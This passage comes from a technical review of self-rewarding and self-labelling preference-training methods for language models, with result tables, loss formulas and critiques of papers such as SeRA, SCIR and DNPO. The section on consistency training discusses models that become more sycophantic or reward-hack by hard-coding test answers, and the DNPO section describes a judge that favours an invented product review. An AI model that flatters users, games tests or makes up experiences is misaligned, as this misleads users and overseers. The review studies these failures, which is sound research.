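Filtering seemed to reduce the bias towards length. Answer length accounted for 13% of the variation in the implicit reward after training on all pairs and 8% after training on the filtered ones, while GPT-4's score accounted for 8% in both cases. Ko and colleagues explain that networks learn the clearer features of their data first and details such as length later. But keeping fewer pairs also means fewer training steps, so some of the reduction could come from stopping earlier.

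They also prove a bound on how often the trained reward misranks pairs. One of its terms is the average distance between the model's estimated preference probabilities and the true ones. Filtering makes this term smaller if large margins mark the pairs that people clearly agree on, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

### What SeRA gained

The next table gives win rates against each model's own SFT version on the AlpacaEval questions, again with Claude 3 as the judge and no length adjustment. The last column shows a version that adds more self-generated pairs to the retained 70%, twice as many as the total number of pairs in the original dataset.

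| Model | DPO | Iterative DPO | SeRA | SeRA with more new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 55.1 | 64.5 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 53.0 | 63.2 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.4 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 92.7 |

With the same number of pairs, SeRA clearly beat iterative DPO on the two smaller models but not on Mistral. Mistral did better only with many more new pairs, which also meant more training. Against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral won 19.7% of comparisons after iterative DPO, 19.5% after SeRA and 27.3% with the larger dataset.

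On two other preference datasets, filtering the old pairs helped a little even without the new answers. On HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, TinyLlama's win rate was 63.0% with iterative DPO, 65.4% with filtered old pairs alone and 66.1% with new pairs added. On a summarisation dataset, the figures were 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%.

The self-labels were also reasonably good. On answers written by Mistral, the pairs chosen by implicit reward overlapped more with Claude 3's choices than the pairs chosen by prompted judging (74% against 62%). But with the dataset size fixed, a mixture of old and new pairs worked better than new pairs alone.

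SeRA also avoided the late collapse seen in some other loops. TinyLlama's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts rose from 70.2% after the second round of training to 73.1% after the third, 74.5% after the fourth and 74.8% after the fifth. GPT-4 had labelled 70% of the pairs in each of these rounds, so we can't credit the confidence filter alone for the stability.

### Two labellers, each right 70% of the time

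An agreement filter needs two labellers that make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 70 of 100 pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49 pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9 (0.3 × 0.3). They agree on 58 pairs, and 49 of those labels, or 84%, are correct. Dropping the other 42 pairs cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%.

If the labellers make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on everything and the filter removes nothing.

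| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy of agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49 | 9 | 42 | 84% |
| Partly shared | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Identical | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |

When two labellers disagree about which of two answers is better, exactly one of them is right. This gives a simple formula for the accuracy of the labels that survive the filter:

accuracy of agreed labels = ½ + (a − ½) / A

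where a is the average accuracy of the two labellers and A is the share of pairs on which they agree. For a given a above one half, more agreement means less improvement from the filter.

CREAM's checkpoints are close to the bottom row of the table. After the second round of self-labelling, successive checkpoints ranked 92% of pairs the same way. Wang and colleagues report that CREAM's ranking accuracy was no higher than 70%, both on self-generated answers with known rankings and on RewardBench. With a = 0.7 and A = 0.92, the formula gives 72% accuracy for the agreed pairs, so keeping only those pairs would raise accuracy by about two points. This estimate is rough because the agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of answers.

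Filtering out prompts with an agreement rate below 0.6 would have removed only 59 of the 9,592 prompts in that round, or less than 1%. Yet about 30% or more of the rankings could be wrong.

According to Wang and colleagues, the checkpoints agree so much because each one trains on labels from the one before and tends to behave like it. They argue that the agreement rate therefore won't fall near zero and reverse all the labels, but this similarity also means that the checkpoints' errors are unlikely to be independent. CREAM still ranked answers more accurately than the plain loop, perhaps because its soft labels reduced the effect of wrong labels.

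SeRA's experiments suggest that whether a separately trained model is a more independent labeller depends on its training data. Ko and colleagues compared the 70% of UltraFeedback that TinyLlama, Pythia and Mistral each selected. For any two of these models, at least 83% of the pairs selected by either were selected by both, compared with about 54% for random selections. Part of this overlap would arise because some pairs are clearer than others. But three models trained on the same preference data could also share a bias, which would not show up as disagreement between them.

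### Prompted judging as the second labeller

A single model's rankings can also conflict when they are obtained in two different ways. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared a model's implicit reward with its own prompted judging in an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B, where prompted judging supplied the labels. Over three rounds, the two methods disagreed on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the newly generated pairs, and on 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% of the pairs from the round before.

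Two labellers that were each right 70% of the time with independent errors would disagree on only 42% of pairs. We'd expect a rate near 50% if at least one of them was guessing. The prompted judge probably was, since its accuracy on RewardBench was only about 50% for this model. Agreement with a judge that is guessing is no evidence that a label is right. If the implicit reward was right 65% of the time, keeping only the pairs where the two agreed would drop half the data and leave labels that were still 65% correct.

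The high rate on older pairs also suggests that the judge's labels conflicted with its earlier ones. The implicit reward should roughly match the labels the model has just trained on, which the previous checkpoint assigned.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train the two labellers to agree, using a method called SCIR. Let P be the probability that the implicit reward gives to the first answer being better, and Q the probability from prompted judging. To get Q, they ask the model which answer is better and read off its probability for each choice, so it doesn't have to write out a verdict. They average the result over two wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. The consistency loss is

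L_con = 1[P > τ] · ( KL(Q ‖ P*) + H(Q) ) + 1[Q > τ] · ( KL(P ‖ Q*) + H(P) )

The asterisk marks a probability that training treats as a fixed target. H is the entropy, which is highest at 50% and zero at complete certainty. Each half of the loss applies only if the labeller providing its target gives one of the answers a probability above τ, which is set to 0.7.

Adding the entropy term H(Q) to the KL divergence leaves −Σ Q log P*, which is lowest when Q puts all its weight on the answer that P favours. For example, if P gives that answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.92 when Q gives it 0.5, 0.50 when Q gives it 0.8 and 0.22 when Q gives it 1. So training pushes the judge past the implicit reward's 80% towards complete certainty. If only one labeller is above the threshold, the other learns from it, even if that labeller is wrong.

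The full loss for a pair is

L = 1[the labels agree] · L_DPO + α · L_con, with α = 1

Any pair can contribute to the consistency term, but only pairs whose two labels agree contribute to the DPO term. The model recomputes both labels at every training step, so a pair can enter or leave the DPO data within a round.

### What agreement training gained

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds with 4,000 prompts each. SCIR used two randomly chosen answers to each prompt, while the other methods used the best and worst of four. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

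| Labeller | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judging | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 | 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 | 1,390 |
| External reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 | 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 | 1,941 |

SCIR scored 10.8 points above the implicit reward alone and 9.0 points above Skywork-Reward, the external reward model. Both leads are much larger than the sampling error of about 1.5 points. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.39 to 6.18, the highest of the four. Scores on general knowledge and grade-school maths barely changed with any of the methods.

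The method also worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 22.06% to 28.81%, 34.83% and 35.02% over the three rounds. With prompted judging alone, it rose from 23.52% to 26.74%, then fell to 24.01%, although the raw win rate kept rising as the answers got longer.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of agreement. SCIR also corrected for length and updated its labels throughout training. Before the first round, Zhou and colleagues trained its model to judge, using 2,000 examples made from 500 Open Assistant preference pairs. The runs that used only the implicit reward had no judging examples, so SCIR's second labeller may have helped partly because it had learned from data outside the loop.

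An ablation removed one part of SCIR at a time, but only in the third round. Every run started from the second-round checkpoint, which scored 18.49%.

| Third-round training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Full SCIR | 24.92 |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.69 |
| Without preference training on agreed pairs | 22.43 |
| Without multiple judging prompts | 23.84 |
| Without the length correction | 23.44 |
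| Without the adaptive reference model | 23.58 |

The adaptive reference is a rule for choosing either the pretrained model or the latest checkpoint as the reference model in the DPO loss, so that the preference holds against both.

No single part accounts for most of the 6.4-point gain in that round. Removing each part lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.5 points, not much more than the sampling error. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model still improved without preference training on agreed pairs because the consistency loss also trains the implicit reward. This suggests that they removed the DPO term altogether in that run. A run that applied DPO to every pair, agreed or not, would have tested the filter more directly.

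The RewardBench results support the filter more strongly. Where the two methods agreed, their labels were more accurate than those from either method alone, both with SCIR and in the ordinary self-rewarding loop, so the judge must have added some information on these pairs despite its poor accuracy. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the agreed labels became more accurate each round with SCIR but gradually less accurate without consistency training.

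Agreement and accuracy can therefore rise together, even though the consistency loss doesn't require it. But these tests used RewardBench's fixed pairs, and the accuracy figures leave out pairs for which a method gave no usable label. The tests don't measure how many labels were right on the answers the model trained on.

### When consistency strengthens a fault

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this by giving 108 models a known fault and then training them to be more consistent. They built these from seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and GPT-OSS families.

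The four faults were:

- sycophancy, tested by whether the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem
- reward hacking, or cheating on tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests
- emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects
- a spurious correlation, in which the model treated any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review was positive

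The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Method | What it does | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Keeps the answer with the highest average log-probability of three | +4.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Generates answers in three ways and picks one with a separate ranking model | −1.7 | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
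| Multi-view consistency | Keeps an answer if it matches the model's answer in another format | +4.2 | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its first draft | +7.8 | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | Adds the model's own grade to its answer | +6.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Bias-augmented training | Trains for the same output with and without a misleading cue | +10.0 | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 |
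| Activation training | Trains for the same internal activations with and without the cue | +18.8 | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 |

Six of the seven methods increased sycophancy on average, from a starting rate of about 78%. Only a quarter of the sycophancy runs reduced it. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually became less common, and the spurious correlation showed no clear pattern. The standard deviation between runs was often larger than the average change.

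Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic answers tended to follow one template of praise and confirmation, while reward hacking took many forms. They found that the training answers written by Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

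The evidence about filters themselves is more mixed. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. In their measurements, fault rates usually differed by less than ten points between low- and high-scoring answers. Training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, so much of the improvement on that fault seems to come simply from training a model on its own answers.

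Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points on average in training without selection, so selecting or revising answers may have caused the increases. Multi-view consistency, the closest of the seven methods to an agreement filter, raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than unselected answers did in matched runs. None of the other methods that generate training answers differed significantly from unselected training in sycophancy. Decoding could account for some of the difference, because the unselected answers came from greedy decoding while several of the methods sampled at random.

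This study doesn't test the implicit-reward loop directly. In its self-rewarding method, the model writes one answer, is prompted with a rubric to grade it from 0 to 5, and then trains on the answer with the grade in front. The method uses no preference pairs, DPO or repeated rounds. Self-confidence uses the model's probabilities, but without a reference model.

A second labeller helps only if it detects the fault, and using an outside one didn't prevent the problem either. When Africa and Mani had a Skywork reward model pick the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

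Consistency training does not always increase sycophancy. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B but changed by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Irpan and colleagues reported in 2025 that bias-augmented and activation consistency training reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. An ordinary model usually answers well when the prompt has no misleading cue, so consistency training spreads its good answers, but their models were already sycophantic without the cue.

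Reward hacking rose in all ten runs of the 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average, whereas it usually fell in the smaller models. Each combination of model and method had only one run at that size.

A developer can check a filter by having people label a few hundred of the model's new pairs and counting the errors that get through. If many of those errors reflect the same bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for agreeing with the user, a stricter threshold won't help much. Correcting that bias directly, as DICE does for length, is more likely to work.

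## Why the gains stop after a few rounds

Some self-labelling loops level off, as SPA roughly did in its third round. Others get worse, as both DICE models did in their third round of self-labelling and the plain loop in CREAM's experiments did over five rounds. One explanation may not cover both patterns, because a model with nothing left to learn should level off, so a drop of almost seven points in one round must mean the model is learning something harmful.

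The table lists five possible causes and what a developer would expect to measure if each were responsible.

| Cause | Expected signs |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Correcting the labels restores the gains |
| Chosen and rejected answers grow alike | Fewer prompts give a clear winner and loser, and using answers from other checkpoints restores the gains |
| Longer answers | The raw win rate rises while the length-controlled rate stays flat or falls |
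| Forgetting | Scores fall on skills that the new pairs don't exercise |
| Optimisation | Scores fall even with correct labels, and a different update rule or an earlier stop helps |

These causes can overlap. For example, similar answers are harder to rank, so a model whose answers grow more alike will probably mislabel more pairs.

### When the worst answers catch up with the best

In an ordinary loop, the current model writes both answers in a pair. As it improves, its worst answers improve too, and its samples become less varied. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompted judging for the labels. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's hidden representations of the two answers became more similar.

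They argue that this starves DPO of a learning signal. The update for one pair is proportional to

β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more likely. If the two answers were identical, the bracket would be zero. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most C times the distance between the two hidden representations, where C is a finite number for each pair. They conclude that the update vanishes as the representations converge.

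That conclusion doesn't follow, because C can differ from pair to pair and may grow as the answers get closer. Suppose a model can reply "yes" or "sure", which mean the same thing in context, and "yes" is labelled as better. Each word has its own weights in the model's final layer. DPO adds a multiple of the prompt's representation to the weights for "yes" and subtracts the same amount from the weights for "sure". For the same margin, this part of the update is exactly as large as it would be for "yes" and "no". The label carries no information, though, because neither answer is better. Training on such pairs could therefore push the model in arbitrary directions instead of leaving it unchanged.

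Temporal Self-Rewarding addresses the problem by taking rejected answers from the initial model and chosen answers from a temporary "future" model when doing so widens the gap between their grades. Training the future model takes an extra DPO run each round, so two rounds of this method should be compared with four ordinary ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o. The starting score was 8.73%.

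| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | Rejected answers from the past | Past and future answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 14.35 | 20.48 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 20.96 | 27.94 |
| 3 | 17.54 | 24.75 | not run |
| 4 | 19.92 | 25.73 | not run |

After four DPO runs each, the full method was 8.0 points ahead of ordinary self-rewarding. The older rejected answers account for 5.8 of those points. The future model adds 2.2, which is close to the sampling error. (The ablation table in the paper gives the full method 24.08% after one round, not the 20.48% reported elsewhere.)

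A wider gap between the answers helps, but the gains still shrink. With past rejected answers, the model gained 6.6 points in the second round, 3.8 in the third and 1.0 in the fourth. Ordinary self-rewarding also kept improving while its score gap collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gains stop because the update vanishes.

Pairing new answers with old ones also risks strengthening unwanted traits. When Roe and colleagues paired answers in a similar way, the traits they had planted often grew stronger. The grades in Temporal Self-Rewarding should offer some protection, as long as the grader doesn't give higher grades to answers that show the trait.

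The number of useful rounds also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found that with ordinary self-rewarding, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 19.96% to 35.57% over four rounds and scored highest in the last one. Llama-3.2-3B went from 2.99% to 3.37% and scored below its starting point in two rounds. These loops used prompted judging, so we can't infer from them how much an implicit reward could improve a 70-billion-parameter model.

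Counting the prompts that still produce a usable pair is another way to check whether answers are growing alike. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a project on clinical reasoning, ran two stages of DPO with an outside scorer. Before each stage, the model attempted 1,000 questions eight times each, and a question was selected only if it produced both a success and a failure. The number selected fell from 586 to 244 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 685 to 631 for Qwen3-32B, but rose slightly for Qwen3-14B. It is unclear from these counts whether the lost questions had become too easy or too hard, but either way, DPO had less to learn from.

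### Trainable noise and new labels

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, give almost the opposite diagnosis, that the chosen and rejected answers are too far apart. They studied SPIN, a self-play method that always takes the chosen answer from an existing dataset and the rejected one from the current model. After the first round, the probabilities of the model's new answers hardly changed from one round to the next. They attribute this to the wide gap in log-probability between the two kinds of answer, which makes the loss so small that further training changes the model little.

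The two diagnoses are about different gaps, since Wang and colleagues measured quality and hidden representations while Yang and colleagues measured log-probability. A gap in log-probability can't make the loss small at the start of a round, because SPIN resets the reference to the current model, so the margin begins at zero for every pair. The loss could still shrink quickly afterwards if the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart.

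Their method, DNPO, makes two changes:

1. GPT-4o-mini scores the dataset's answer and the model's answer from 0 to 100, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. In about 30% of cases, the model's answer was at least as good, so SPIN's fixed labels were often wrong or arbitrary.
2. A small added layer puts random noise into the reference model's predictions for the rejected answer. The layer learns how much noise to add in order to shrink the margin, while the policy trains to widen it. A penalty keeps the noise from growing too large.

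On average, the noise lowers the reference model's probability for the rejected answer, which raises that answer's implicit reward. If the log-probability drops by 20 and β is 0.1, the margin starts at −2 instead of zero. The weight on the pair, σ(−margin), is then 0.88 instead of 0.5, so the policy takes larger steps. A higher learning rate might give some of the same benefit, but the ablations don't test this.

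The SPIN and DNPO runs both began with one ordinary SPIN round. Zephyr's average score on six benchmarks was 58.7% before any SPIN training, 58.6% after four rounds of SPIN, and 61.2% when DNPO replaced SPIN in the last three rounds. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 51.4% to 51.7% with SPIN and to 52.8% with DNPO.

Yang and colleagues also applied each change to a single round of an ordinary SPIN run on Zephyr.

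| Change to that round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| New labels | 59.7 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| Fixed noise | 59.6 | 59.4 | 58.7 |
| Trainable noise | 60.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| New labels and trainable noise | 60.4 | 60.4 | 59.5 |

Adding noise improved SPIN without any new labels, so wrong labels weren't the only thing limiting it. But the differences are about one point, and every change helped least in the last round.

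DNPO is also weak evidence about self-labelling, because GPT-4o-mini supplies the labels. It is also unclear whether the new labels are always better. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The dataset's answer is that the respondent can't buy clothes, while the model's answer describes a blouse as if the model had bought it. Yang and colleagues count the invented review as the better answer. A model trained on labels like this would learn to make up experiences, and a judge with the same preference would score that as an improvement.

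### A flat average can hide forgetting

SPIN's average score on Zephyr barely moved over four rounds, but the model was still changing, and its gains on one test cancelled its losses on another. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 34.0% to 38.3%, while maths accuracy on GSM8K fell from 31.8% to 27.5%.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain every plateau. In Temporal Self-Rewarding's experiments, four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 55.0%, and scores on science questions and coding also rose slightly. But a loop can still damage behavior that its labels don't cover. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model for several passes on pairs the model had judged itself. Some answers then read as if a stakeholder in the user's situation had written them, not an assistant. One more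 pass, with labels for that fault alone, fixed it.

### Wrong labels and a changing judge

Wrong labels can harm a model within a single round and also make the next round's labels worse. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. Their models judged their own answers with a yes-or-no prompt and trained on the results with DPO for three rounds. They used GPT-5 as the standard for both the answers and the judgements.

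On a safety task, Llama-3.1-8B's judgements initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Training on those labels raised the share of acceptable answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. Zhu and colleagues then reversed some of the correct labels. With 5% of them reversed, the share rose by only 0.3 points, and with 10% reversed, it fell by 6.1 points. Reversing 15% lowered agreement with GPT-5 to 72.1%, and the share of acceptable answers fell by 13.3 points. When they corrected wrong labels instead, the share rose to as much as 95.6%.

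They also ran a version that kept the initial model as the judge throughout. Both versions shared the same first update on the corrupted labels, so any later difference came from letting the judge change.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Further loss after the first update, changing judge | Further loss, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

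At 72.1% agreement, the first update must have lowered the score by only about half a point, so nearly all the damage came from the loop. This is the most direct evidence for the critics' claim that errors build up. With unaltered labels, an updated judge finished slightly ahead of a frozen one (92.2% against 91.5%), a much smaller gain than the loss with bad labels.

The threshold is different for other models and tasks, and an implicit reward may respond differently to bad updates than a yes-or-no judgement does. DICE's labels agreed with GPT-4o's about 70% of the time and still improved the model for two rounds. But that figure comes from comparing pairs of answers, while the safety results come from judging one answer at a time, so we can't use the safety results to predict how DICE will perform.

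Better labels didn't prevent the plateau. Llama-3.2-3B's labels initially matched GPT-5's only 71.8% of the time, and its share of acceptable answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three rounds of training on them. When Zhu and colleagues corrected at least 30% of the wrong labels, the model improved for a round or two and then levelled off. Qwen-2.5-7B, with no labels altered, gained 2.2 points, then 1.0, then 0.3, finishing at 90.1%. A model that already gives acceptable answers to nine prompts in ten has few mistakes left to learn from. On this task, bad labels explain the declines better than they explain the plateaus.

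### Longer answers can hide a plateau

Whether a loop has stopped improving can depend on which win rate a developer reads. These are SPA's scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Measure | DPO on seed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled | 9.03 | 10.57 | 16.23 | 15.39 |
| Raw | 7.68 | 11.89 | 19.94 | 21.13 |

In the third round, the model's raw rate was still rising, but its length-controlled rate had started to fall. Neither change is larger than the sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the safest reading is that progress had roughly stopped.

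The second- and third-round scores come from different experiments in the SPA paper, but the settings appear to match. Both runs used 2,000 seed pairs and started from a DPO model with the same two scores, and the third round continued the full method. The same raw rate of 19.94% also appears for a three-round run without extrapolation, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

A judge that favours long answers can produce this pattern even if quality doesn't change. Suppose a model wins 16% of comparisons when its answers are the same length as its opponent's. If its answers then get longer each round, and each increase adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, its raw win rate rises to 19%, 22% and then 26% over three rounds. An accurate length correction would keep the score at 16%.

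Four of the Temporal Self-Rewarding runs show the same split between the first and second rounds. AutoJ, an external judge, graded the answers in two of them.

| Model and grader | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, own grades | 4.79 → 3.41 | 5.71 → 8.20 |
| Mistral-7B, own grades | 32.11 → 30.58 | 32.05 → 35.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoJ-6B | 22.67 → 22.30 | 24.47 → 28.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoJ-13B | 26.61 → 19.87 | 31.30 → 35.40 |

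Only the last of the length-controlled drops is clearly larger than the sampling error. That run used an external judge, so the problem isn't limited to models that label their own answers. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 14.7 to 22.4 at the same time, so a developer looking only at that benchmark and the raw win rate would have seen two large improvements.

The length-controlled rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, because some prompts need long answers and the correction is a statistical estimate. But when the two rates diverge, as they also did in one of SCIR's prompted-judging runs, a rising raw rate is poor evidence that the loop is still working.

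### Collapse with a reliable reward

Training can also fail when the labels are right. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen and colleagues conclude that optimisation dynamics alone can make self-training regress. They base this on an experiment in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026). Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded answers more likely. Programs were rewarded only if they passed automatic tests, so no learned judge was involved. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

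A penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't prevent this. The next table shows the pass rate, in percent, at the start, peak and end of three 50-step runs, each continuing from the one before.

| KL penalty | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 → 100 → 6 | 63 → 96 → 75 | 69 → 100 → 22 |
| Fixed | 25 → 100 → 7 | 56 → 100 → 10 | 75 → 94 → 8 |
| Increasing | 31 → 100 → 0 | 63 → 100 → 6 | 63 → 100 → 0 |

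With no penalty, the model ended the first run with a pass rate of 6% and began the second at 63%, which is strange for a collapsed model. Either the problems differed a lot in difficulty, or the pass rate at a single step depends heavily on which few problems the model happened to get.

The same doubt applies to Lin's test of whether a collapsed model can recover. Training for 20 more steps from the peak checkpoint ended at 81%, while training from a collapsed checkpoint ended at 0%. But the average pass rates over those 20 steps were nearly the same, at 27% and 24%.

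Lin's comparison of update rules is more convincing because it averages over five random seeds. After ten short runs in sequence, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO, the algorithm Zhong used. The reward was the same in both cases, so the update rule affected the result. GRPO still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run.

Other work on code suggests that reliable rewards make collapse less likely but do not rule it out. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), training against a fixed reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while two methods that ran the programs to check them stayed stable. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter coding agent whose reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014 in 29 steps. The agent had begun to write commands as ordinary text instead of running them. Soon almost every attempt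 failed, which left no successes to compare with the failures, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

None of these experiments used DPO or an implicit reward, so they show only that a third-round decline like DICE's doesn't have to come from wrong labels. Rerunning DICE's third round with accurate outside labels and everything else unchanged would help to identify the cause of its decline, because if the score still fell, wrong labels couldn't be the whole cause.

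A developer can limit the damage without knowing the cause by keeping the best checkpoint. Lin started each new run from the previous run's peak and stopped it three steps after the step where that peak had occurred. The final pass rate averaged 22.2% over three seeds, about twice that of plain REINFORCE. Lin could find the peak because automatic tests scored every step. The implicit reward can't identify the peak in a self-labelling loop, because its margins can keep growing while the answers get worse. After every round, the developer needs to collect a score from outside the loop, such as human ratings of answers to a fixed set of prompts.
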